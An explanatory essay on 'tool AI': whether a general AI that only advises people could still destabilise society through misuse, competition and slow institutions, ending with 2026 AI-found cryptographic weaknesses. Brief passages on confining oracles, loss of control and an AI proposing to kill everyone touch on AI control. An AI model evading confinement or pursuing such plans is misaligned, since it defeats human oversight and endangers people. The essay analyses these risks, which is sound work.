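# How a General AI Used Only as a Tool Could Still Destabilise the World

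## What is a tool AI, and could a general intelligence be one?

A tool AI is an AI system that gives information, designs or plans to a person, who then decides whether to act on them. People usually contrast it with an agent, which acts in pursuit of a goal without a person approving each action. A program that lists flights and their prices is a tool, but it would be an agent if it also picked a flight and paid for it. The distinction matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as skilled people across most intellectual work. Much of the worry about AGI concerns what the machine itself might do. Limiting it to informing people seems to address that worry, but it leaves people free to act on whatever the machine tells them.

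The term "tool AI" comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in May 2012. He was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend giving money to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of future AGI. The institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a numerical score for possible states of the world, and to reshape the world to make that score as high as possible. If it did, the outcome would depend on writing the right function, and Karnofsky thought that even the best team would probably get it wrong. He also thought the institute had not asked why an AGI must act at all.

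His example was Google Maps. The program compares several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or go another way. The scores don't depend on whether the driver follows the route, so misleading the driver would not raise them. Karnofsky then generalised the example into two short instruction sets, where A is an action, P is the quantity the user wants more of, and D is the data the program already has.

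| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action A would make P largest, given D | Work out which action A would make P largest, given D |
| Step 2 | Describe A to a person in plain terms, with its likely intermediate effects and the other actions that score well on P | Carry out A |

The first row is the same in both columns because a tool in this sense produces a plan exactly as clever, or as terrible, as the one the agent would have executed. The only difference is in step 2, where a person can look at the plan.

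In *Tools versus agents*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates the difference with a very capable AI that is asked to prevent human suffering. It finds two plans that score highly, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent may simply start on the first, while a tool prints both and the reader picks the second. Armstrong doubted that this difference mattered much, because a real plan would look more like a list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type, and a reader could judge it only through the tool's own summary.

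### Tools and oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gave the standard definition of an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Karnofsky insisted that his tool was different because it had no aims. The oracles he had read about were either agents with their own aims, which their builders hoped to confine by force, or systems with a utility function carefully built to make them want to answer helpfully. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes a similar distinction. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a reading-group discussion of the book, quotes its definition of a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour".

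So people have used these words for two separate properties. One is whether a system has goals, and the other is how it interacts with the world. The second is much easier to arrange. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that essentially any AGI can become an oracle if its builders constrain how it interacts with the world, but also that keeping a highly intelligent system within such limits may not be feasible.

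"Tool AI" is best understood as an arrangement in which the system informs and a person decides. An oracle is the narrow case that only answers what someone asks. This definition leaves out whether the system has goals, which is not what matters when harm comes through people's own decisions. A correct recipe for a poison works equally well whether or not the program that printed it had goals. Whether a tool AI also has hidden aims is a real but separate question.

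### Degrees of agency

Most real systems fall between programs that only report and programs that only act. Some draft an email and wait for a click, some send it unless someone objects within a minute, and some send it and notify the user afterwards. The phrase "human in the loop" describes systems whose output a person must approve before it takes effect. One participant in the *Superintelligence* discussion offered a rough test that works for most of these cases, which is that a tool always waits and does nothing by default.

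Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that humanity should not build full AGI. His essay describes AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside input or oversight, generality is the breadth of tasks it can take on, and intelligence is how well it performs them. All three come in degrees, so the entries below are simplifications. The examples are Aguirre's.

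| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | high | low | low |
| Small language model | low | high | low |
| AlphaGo, the Go-playing program | low | low | high |
| Self-driving car | high | low | high |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | high | high | low |
| Highly capable general system that is passive | low | high | high |
| Full AGI, in Aguirre's sense | high | high | high |

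Aguirre considers systems with one property the least troublesome. Those with two have wider uses and carry more risk, and managing them will take major effort. Aguirre wants governments to prohibit the systems in the last row. The row above it describes general-purpose tool AI, which is broad and very able but passive. The scheme does not imply that such AI is harmless. Aguirre writes that calling something a tool means only that it is not inherently unsafe, which is true of a chainsaw but not of a pet tiger.

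Writers define both "AGI" and "tool AI" in different ways. Aguirre includes autonomy in the definition of AGI (the letters also stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence), which would make a tool-only AGI a contradiction in terms. Most writers on tool AI use AGI to mean ability across most intellectual work. Under that definition there is no contradiction, because a system can be able to plan a company's entire strategy and still have no means of sending a letter. Aguirre also uses "Tool AI" more broadly, to include narrow agents under firm human control, such as a competent program with a guaranteed limit on what it can affect. The stricter usage covers only systems that leave it to a person to act.

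### Strict and loose tools

A system that only informs people may still have to act in order to inform them. A strict tool only sends text to a person, using what it learned in training and what the user has typed. A loose tool also searches the web, opens documents, or writes and runs small programs before it answers.

A hospital pharmacist might ask an AI where to find a drug that has run short. A strict tool can name the usual manufacturers and suggest substitutes, though some of these may be out of date. A loose tool can look up this morning's stock lists, calculate how long each supplier's quantity would last, and sort the results. An agent places the order. If the pharmacist reads the answer and discards it, the strict tool has changed nothing in the outside world and the loose tool has left little more than entries in server logs, but the agent has already spent the hospital's money.

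Karnofsky's original proposal already allowed for a strict tool to become a loose one, and to go somewhat further. Some critics had objected that a program must gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool treats its data set as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report this and explain why, and a person can decide whether to collect it. But he allowed the tool a predetermined set of simple, safe actions for collecting more data, such as Google queries, and he expected people to drop particular steps of human review once experience had shown they were unnecessary.

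How close a loose tool is to an agent depends on its permissions. A program that can only read web pages is close to a strict tool. One that can run any code on a machine with an internet connection could, in principle, send messages or alter files. A user who believes it is "just answering" is then relying on its behaviour, because nothing physically stops it from doing more. A strict tool is considerably less capable, since it cannot check a fact that changed yesterday or test whether the code it proposes runs.

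### Could an AGI be a tool?

Karnofsky thought a general intelligence could be a tool, and that this should be the default expectation. Practically every program he knew of could run as a tool, including ones that people had seen acting as agents. Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its candidate answers with a score beside each. He also had an intuition, held without great confidence, that thinking seems to involve listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If programmers can separate those steps in the code, they can replace the instruction to execute an action with one to display the scored options.

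He also answered the objection that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself and that this process must produce an agent. He suggested that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. He conceded that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool mode, such as copying and enhancing a human mind without understanding how it works.

That concession looks larger now than it did in 2012. Karnofsky was picturing software that people write, with a step 1 and a step 2 that a programmer can point to. Today's leading models are neural networks, which Aguirre describes as enormous collections of numbers that a training process adjusts little by little, and whose workings even their makers cannot read, so nobody can open one and delete the part that acts. Developers can still separate advice from action outside the network, because the network produces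 text and ordinary software either shows that text to a person or runs it as a command. Developers control this software completely, so an AGI that is a tool in its dealings with the world is plainly possible. It may or may not be possible to build one with nothing inside it that resembles a goal.

Even if a general AI could be a tool, people might not keep it as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that tool AI was neither simple nor the obvious way to build AGI, and the essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools. Karnofsky also changed his mind, on a narrower point. He had supposed that experts were calm about AI for good reasons, and that the tool–agent distinction was a strong candidate for one of them. Karnofsky (2016) reported in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he no longer believed this,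 because he had concluded that there was no field of experts on the question.

### Where things stand in late 2026

For some years the prediction held up fairly well. In 2017, Sarma and Hay's *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* identified question-answering programs such as Wolfram Alpha, which draws on a large curated store of facts, as existing oracles. The general-purpose chatbots that followed were far broader, but they too mostly talked. As late as March 2025, Aguirre described them as tool-like assistants that generally took no actions on their own. Aguirre attributed this partly to design, but largely to the systems not yet being competent enough to be trusted with complex actions.

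They have since become competent enough. In July 2026 OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that acts across a user's apps and files and can stay with a project for hours. The older conversational mode remains, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, the user chooses Chat or Work when starting a task. According to Chico State's help page *ChatGPT Work*, Work adds the ability to run code with internet access, operate a browser, and hand parts of a job to sub-agents. Anthropic's leading public model goes further. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it can run loosely defined engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

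Little now separates a tool from an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and produced a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best of 240. A strict tool could provide such a proof, since a proof is text. But the same model also fills in online forms and updates customer records. It is designed to fall somewhere between a tool and an agent. If the user does not answer its questions, it goes ahead on sensible assumptions, but it waits for a reply before consequential decisions. On the day of its release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, and left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as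 GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

An AGI that is only a tool is therefore a thought experiment and a policy proposal, not a product anyone can buy. Aguirre's proposal would make developers liable for harm, without proof of fault, when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. It would exempt systems that are passive, narrow or weak. Related ideas include Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and a scenario in which the world has kept to tool AI until 2035.

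Tool-like *use*, by contrast, is common. Whenever someone asks a model a question, reads the reply and acts on it, the model has served as a tool, whatever else it can do. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examines how people rely on language models for subjective personal questions, a looser sense of "oracle" than the one above. In its preregistered experiment, participants sent more messages of this kind to an AI than to a partner they believed to be human, and those who described AI in warmer terms sent more of them. Because people already use models as tools, there is evidence about the effects of such use even though nobody has built a pure tool AI. This evidence needs some care, since the same models also take actions, and a study of "AI use" may mix both.

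### What "destabilising" means

To destabilise a society is to change it faster or more deeply than its institutions can absorb, so that they fail at their basic tasks. Suppose half of a country's office clerks move to other work over thirty years, while colleges retrain them and unemployment insurance pays on time. The institutions still work, so the country has not been destabilised. It would be if the same technology caused the same change in three years, and the insurance fund ran dry and the colleges turned most applicants away. Because the effect depends on the pace of change and how much a country's institutions can handle, one tool may destabilise one country and cause only minor problems in another.

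Destabilisation by a tool AI differs from the two disasters that dominate writing about AGI, which are extinction and loss of control to a machine. In a loss of control, people can no longer stop or correct a system that is pursuing its own aims. In a society destabilised by a tool, people are still there and make every decision, and no machine is resisting them. Many of their decisions may be individually sensible. Recovery remains possible, though it could be slow and the damage in the meantime very large.

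Aguirre relies on that difference in arguing for tools. Aguirre grants that such systems would still be "highly disruptive", but argues that people can govern their risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies. Tools do seem more governable than an uncontrollable superintelligence, but the argument is weaker as reassurance, because governing them requires working courts, regulators and legislatures, which are among the institutions that a destabilising tool would strain.

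## Why would an AI that takes no actions be dangerous?

The case for worrying about a tool AI is mostly a case about the people who use its answers. It has four premises.

1. The system produces discoveries, designs and plans better than human experts can produce.
2. People with goals of their own use it.
3. Those people's actions interact, and many of the people are competing.
4. Institutions adapt more slowly than the new abilities spread.

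If all four premises hold, a society could suffer great disruption even though the machine has no goals. It is hard to determine how great the disruption would be, and different harms depend on different premises. For example, mass unemployment could happen without anyone intending harm, while a lone poisoner with a good recipe could do harm even if there were no competitors.

The argument also lacks a connection between very useful knowledge and dangerous knowledge. All four premises could be true of a machine that produced only theorems about prime numbers, without harming society. The scientist Michael Nielsen has tried to supply the missing connection in a series of essays.

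### Answers better than an expert's

In a few fields, machines already do better than experts. GPT-6 Astra's proof about pairs of primes improved on the previous best result, and AI systems found new weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. It is less clear whether AI will outperform experts across science and engineering. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) considers the objection that research is limited by more than intelligence. On this view, much of science depends on observations that sometimes take many years, and even a million brilliant advisers would have to wait for the results. Nielsen replies that superhuman AI would remove many of today's bottlenecks, partly because robots could collect data faster than people do, though new bottlenecks would then appear.

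That reply is weaker for a tool. Nielsen is discussing artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and he assumes that it can also act in the physical world. A tool can propose an experiment, but a person has to run it. The premise is therefore strongest where text is the finished product, as with a proof, a computer program or a negotiating plan, and weakest for drugs and new materials, where a design may be only the start of years of testing.

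Some sceptics doubt that a system trained on published work can do more than repeat it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, replies that much of an outstanding scientist's work is combining knowledge from the literature. His example is AlphaFold, a program trained on public data that became better than human specialists at predicting the shapes of proteins.

### Why useful knowledge is also dangerous

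The main claim of *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) is that a deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. Understanding how something works lets people control it, and they can usually use that control to make outcomes better or worse. Nielsen's example is gene therapy, which uses modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Its designers want to control how well a virus avoids the immune system and how often it causes lethal side effects. Someone who wanted to harm people would want to control the same things.

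Nielsen finds the same pattern in physics. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how anyone could have had the first two without the third. The mathematician John von Neumann drew a similar lesson in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them, and that the most useful ones can also be the most destabilising.

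Nielsen therefore concludes that people have worried too much about whether machines will escape human control. "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred", he writes. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. Doubting that machines will rebel is therefore not enough reason to relax, because such power could do harm in other ways.

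The claim has limits, and Nielsen admits some of them in a footnote. The picture of a dial that turns both ways does not fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction that takes off abruptly past a threshold. He also treats it as an open, empirical question whether deeper understanding brings more good than harm in our particular universe. So the argument gives good reason to expect some dangerous knowledge along with the useful kind. It doesn't show how much there will be, or how cheaply anyone could use it. (Nielsen's own guess is gloomy. He thinks it very likely that ASI would uncover cheap and simple ways to end civilisation, a possibility that Nick Bostrom named the vulnerable world hypothesis.)

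Nielsen mostly accepts that this is the familiar problem of dual-use technology, such as fertiliser that can also make bombs. His concern is with scientific ingenuity in general, and AI matters because it could compress centuries of discovery into a short time. But a general AI tool differs from older dual-use technologies in two ways. A single model can help with chemistry, propaganda and tax law, whereas a uranium enrichment plant does one job. The model can also be copied for almost nothing, while a second plant costs about as much as the first.

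When an AI's answer is useless without rare materials or equipment, governments can still restrict access to them. According to Nielsen, at least two people have worked out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons, but as far as he knows nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. The new danger lies mostly in cases where the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge.

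### The user supplies the goals

People with goals will certainly use a capable tool. It is harder to say whether they could do the kind of damage with it that writers on AI usually expect from a machine with its own goals.

Early writing on oracles mentioned the problem only briefly. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively, and that its answers might be dangerous, before turning to whether the oracle itself would be a threat. Bostrom gave the operator more attention in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on that chapter, includes the point that people might misuse an oracle "even if it works as intended". Bostrom's reason was that an oracle would be a source of immense power, possibly enough that no one could stop its operator, and that the operator might have no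 right to that power or might use it badly.

Bostrom compared the oracle with a "sovereign", an AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world. A sovereign's builders could in principle design it to give no person or group special influence, whereas an oracle answers whoever is asking. An oracle also isn't much less capable in the end, because its user can carry out its plans. Bostrom still saw real safety advantages in an oracle, mainly that people can confine it more easily, but he didn't think they settled which of the two was safer.

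Access to a general AI becomes a form of power even if nobody intends harm. As *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out, any real system has limited resources, so somebody has already made trade-offs about which users it will serve.

A user can also supply the planning that a tool lacks. A spy service, for example, already has staff who plan. They could ask a tool how to enter a rival's networks, decide for themselves when to strike and when to lie low, and ask for more advice whenever something went wrong. The tool would never form an aim or malfunction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as its makers intended. Much of the literature on AI catastrophe instead concerns highly capable machines that make their own strategic plans, and Sienicki and Sienicki cite Joe Carlsmith's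 work on power-seeking AI as an example.

Taken together, the spies and their tool seem to be an agent with goals, which the existing theory of dangerous agents already covers. But the remedy depends on whether the bad goals are in the machine or in the people using it. Keeping bad goals out of a machine is a problem of AI design, while keeping a capable tool away from people with bad goals is a problem of access, law and inspection, where governments have long experience and a mixed record.

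People are also easier to catch than software because they send messages, hire staff and buy equipment. Each person can supervise only a limited number of plans at once. A plot that people carry out with a tool should therefore be slower and more visible than one carried out by many AI agents, which is an advantage of tools.

The objection is weaker when nobody intends the harm. If a hundred thousand companies each follow sensible advice and together cause a crisis, one can call each company and its tool an agent, but none of those agents was trying to cause the crisis.

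### Sensible choices with bad results

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), the standard short account of harm that nobody intends, begins with the railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced each European government to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case as an illustration.

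One example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state feels safe if it could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, which usually means hiding some of its missiles, for instance in submarines. Suppose a rival uses AI to analyse sensor data and becomes good at finding them. The first state now fears losing its missiles before it can use them, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire early, even if it only wants to defend itself. An AI tool that only produced better maps would be enough to create this danger, without controlling any weapon.

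Fear of a breakthrough could have a similar effect before it arrives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how AI might give one state weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces, leaving them at its mercy. Leaders who expect this may take preventive action, which could lead to conflict.

Most interaction and competition, however, does no such damage. Rival firms with better tools may offer lower prices, and defenders can consult the same tools as attackers. The third premise leads to trouble only when one party's gain makes the others less secure and nobody can safely hold back alone. Arms races and some markets meet those conditions, but there is still little evidence that AI will create many more such situations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the plausibility of their own nuclear scenario remains to be seen.

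### Institutions that fall behind

The last premise is that society is slow to build defences against new dangers. Nielsen uses fire as an example. People protect cities with building codes, fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades, not by making matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on such measures. Building codes take decades to write and enforce, even though a match takes only a second to light. Nielsen expects defences against AI-assisted discoveries to be similarly slow, because a society-wide response can move only as fast as the institutions that carry it out.

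Sienicki and Sienicki put the comparison in symbols. Let *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) stand for what AI systems can do, at time *t*, that has serious consequences. Let *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*) stand for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap between them is

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*),

and it widens whenever the first quantity grows faster than the second. Nobody has a scale for measuring either one, so the formula is shorthand and can't yield a forecast. It does expose a weakness in the premise. A widening gap may be harmless if safeguards began with plenty of margin, while a gap that stays constant may already be too wide. Slow institutions are therefore not enough to produce a crisis. They have to be slow enough, for long enough, to use up whatever margin they had.

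For each failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol, Nielsen himself counts thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. His best example is aviation, where deaths per passenger fell roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. But airlines had strong reasons to improve, because a crash is immediate, public and ruinous for the company involved. Markets do much worse when harm arrives late or falls on third parties, as it did with asbestos and does with carbon emissions. Many harms from tool AI look more like those of asbestos, because they may fall on people other than the company that sells the advice and the customer who profits from it.

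Institutions can use the tools too. A regulator could draft a rule in an afternoon instead of a year. But the consultation, the vote, the court challenge and the training of inspectors would still take about as long as before, because people deliberately built in much of that delay so that those affected could object.

Even if institutions fall behind, they may catch up, as countries have after wars and depressions, and the harm would then be recoverable. This objection succeeds against anyone who argues directly from tool AI to human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that severe disruption is a much weaker claim than permanent catastrophe, and each step from one to the other needs its own evidence.

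A disaster is worth preventing even if the world eventually recovers, as it did from the Great Depression. Recovery also can't be assumed, since it may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure that failed to prevent the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower danger, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer realistically take them back. That could happen without any single disaster to recover from.

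### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide AI risks by what would have to change to prevent the harm. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, and a more careful engineer might have prevented it. In misuse, a person uses the system unethically, so the remedy is to deter that person or deny them access. Structural harm arises from the situation people are in, and changing any one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

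A tool can lead to accidents when human reviewers approve a design without noticing its flaws. Expert review can fail badly even without AI, as the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo showed in 1954. Nielsen recounts that the bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert took part in the reaction.

Real cases often belong to more than one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, the death was an accident, but competition had made it more likely. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that investigators found the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars.

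In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre gives a more concrete list of risks, with four classes that would remain if the world built only tool AI. The table adds the category each mainly falls into.

| Aguirre's class of risk | Main category | Remedies he suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help for people who could not get it before | Misuse | Better safeguards, and strict limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to alter |
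| Machines that pass for people, in scams and in public debate | Misuse, with structural damage to trust | Laws against impersonation, and records of where content came from |
| Automation of people's work | Structure | A basic income or stake in assets for everyone, and better rewards for work that is hard to automate |
| Personalised persuasion and capture of attention | Misuse and structure | Privacy and data rules, and assistants that are loyal to the user |

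In the first class, the tool's obedience matters as much as its knowledge. A rich criminal can already try to hire a team of chemists to make a weapon, but has to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A tool without safeguards would supply the skill without refusing. The second class depends more on volume. A strict tool can write a convincing message for a swindler, but the swindler still has to send it. Impersonating millions of people requires software that sends messages without asking the user first. Aguirre uses "tool AI" broadly enough to allow some software of that kind.

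*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 specialists estimated the chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming no new safeguards, the average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% for competitive races. Both figures are rough and need discounting, because a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The dangerous-capabilities figure needs further discounting here because that category also includes machines with aims of their own.

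The second scenario, in which governments and companies adopt practical safeguards, is more relevant to tools. Five risks still exceeded 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. People could cause these three using an AI that has no goals of its own.

Aguirre hoped that people could manage tool AI as long as the tools stayed about as capable as the best systems of early 2025. Today's leading models are well past that point, so his reassurance no longer applies to the tools people use.

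## Can an answer alone do damage?

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and checking who sent them, provided a real test of this question in 2026. Between July and December, AI companies announced that work with their models had uncovered weaknesses in several cryptographic methods. The results were written mathematics, which a tool AI could also have produced. No public evidence shows that anyone has used them to steal anything. But they have already ended one promising design, and browser makers, governments and AI companies are now replacing parts of the internet's security sooner than they had planned.

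### Why encryption depends on hard problems

When someone types a card number into an online shop, the browser scrambles it so that only the shop can read it, even though the two share no secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography makes this possible with calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest such methods, the shop picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can unscramble it. Multiplying 53 by 61 is quick, but finding those primes from their product, 3,233, takes some trial and error. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and an ordinary computer would need trillions of years to find their primes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*.

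Nobody has proved that breaking RSA must take a long time. People trust it because able mathematicians have looked for a quick method for decades without finding one. This kind of security depends on such methods remaining undiscovered, so a new idea can weaken it without anyone touching a computer. A weakness in the mathematics is harder to fix than a bug in a program, which the maker can patch, because it affects every correct implementation. Users have to switch to a longer key or a different method.

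An answer alone has disrupted computer security before. In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor found a way to factor large numbers quickly on a quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum effects to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. No such machine existed then, and none is yet large enough to break a real encryption key. Even so, governments and companies are replacing RSA and related encryption methods, largely because of Shor's algorithm. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, rely on other problems that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

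How much a weakness matters depends on how far it reduces the attacker's work. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, points out that adding one bit to a key adds almost no work for the defender but doubles the work of guessing it. This greatly favours defenders as long as attackers have no better method than guessing. Each bit of strength that a shortcut removes halves the attacker's work, so a shortcut that makes a 128-bit key only as strong as a 64-bit one reduces that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

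Hard mathematical problems also protect digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine and a phone check that an update came from its maker. An attacker who could solve these problems could forge signatures to impersonate a bank or a software company, as well as read encrypted messages.

### HAWK and AES, July 2026

On 28 July Anthropic published two results from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only vetted organisations could use. The first concerned HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mythos improved the best known attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a reduction by a factor of about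 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of its advantage over its rivals. They withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, as ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports.

The second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides share a key. The version involved scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weakened versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos found an attack on a seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack doesn't affect full AES, and it is impractical even against seven rounds because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt about 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing.

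Neither result forced a change to any working system. HAWK failed before anyone adopted it, and standards competitions exist to find such failures early. Had it failed five years after adoption, its users would have had to replace it under pressure. The price is more worrying, because many companies and criminal groups, as well as governments, could afford a budget of $100,000. The person who ran the HAWK project was also not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

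### The lattice papers, 30 November

Anthropic's next results concerned methods that people already use. In 2024 NIST had published two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One gave a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards faster than any earlier method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. For keys of realistic size it is much slower than existing attacks, according to the company's statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes in full.

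Twenty-one researchers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such findings. They called the computation the attack requires "galactic" and estimated that the number of quantum operations would have at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Reviewers told NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the necessary machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

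The result is still evidence about future security. Anthropic said it had become less confident in the long-term security of "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes the two standards efficient. The other three papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the review group expected someone to improve the attack soon and thought the main question was whether improvements could ever make it possible to break the standards themselves.

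The papers caused a scare before they appeared. Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers on 16 November. The blogger thezvi's day-by-day account, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, begins on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic bombshells. The next day *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption. That weekend an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's new website without explaining it, and speculation settled on RSA-2048, a common form of RSA that the papers don't affect. Some experts told CNN that the silence had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms. The rumour of an answer did more immediate harm here than the answer itself, though the harm was brief.

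### The undisclosed weaknesses, December

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called new discoveries by AI companies, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. These statements are compatible because a weakness can be serious for a few valuable targets while posing little immediate risk to most people.

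The agencies did not say which methods were at risk. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to flaws in some of the encryption and signature methods that internet users rely on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat, but they moved the replacement of their own encryption up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

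Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, understands that there has been a substantial advance in breaking at least one widely used public-key method with ordinary computers. Such an advance would be more urgent than Shor's algorithm, because an attacker would not have to wait for a quantum computer. Mozilla's engineers are planning as if a well-funded state could now break such a method, and they call this an "immediate but narrow threat".

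*Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that several cryptographers suspect P-256, a standard based on elliptic curves, which are a different source of hard problems from factoring. Within two days of the NSA's advisory, Google and Mozilla said they were moving away from P-256. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027, and that visitors to a site that still relies on such a key will see a full-page warning. Certificate authorities vouch for websites' identities, so a forger who broke one authority's key could impersonate any number of sites.

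Website operators have a little over three months to replace certificates from issuers that use P-256 keys. Those issuers produced about 173 million of the 629 million new certificates counted in November, or 27.5%, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026).

### The case against alarm

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT and a member of the review group, told NPR that the lattice attack was no reason to worry about banking, because it would need quantum computers at least as large as the Earth. He also wanted people with the best AI models to keep attacking encryption, since people come to trust methods that withstand such attacks.

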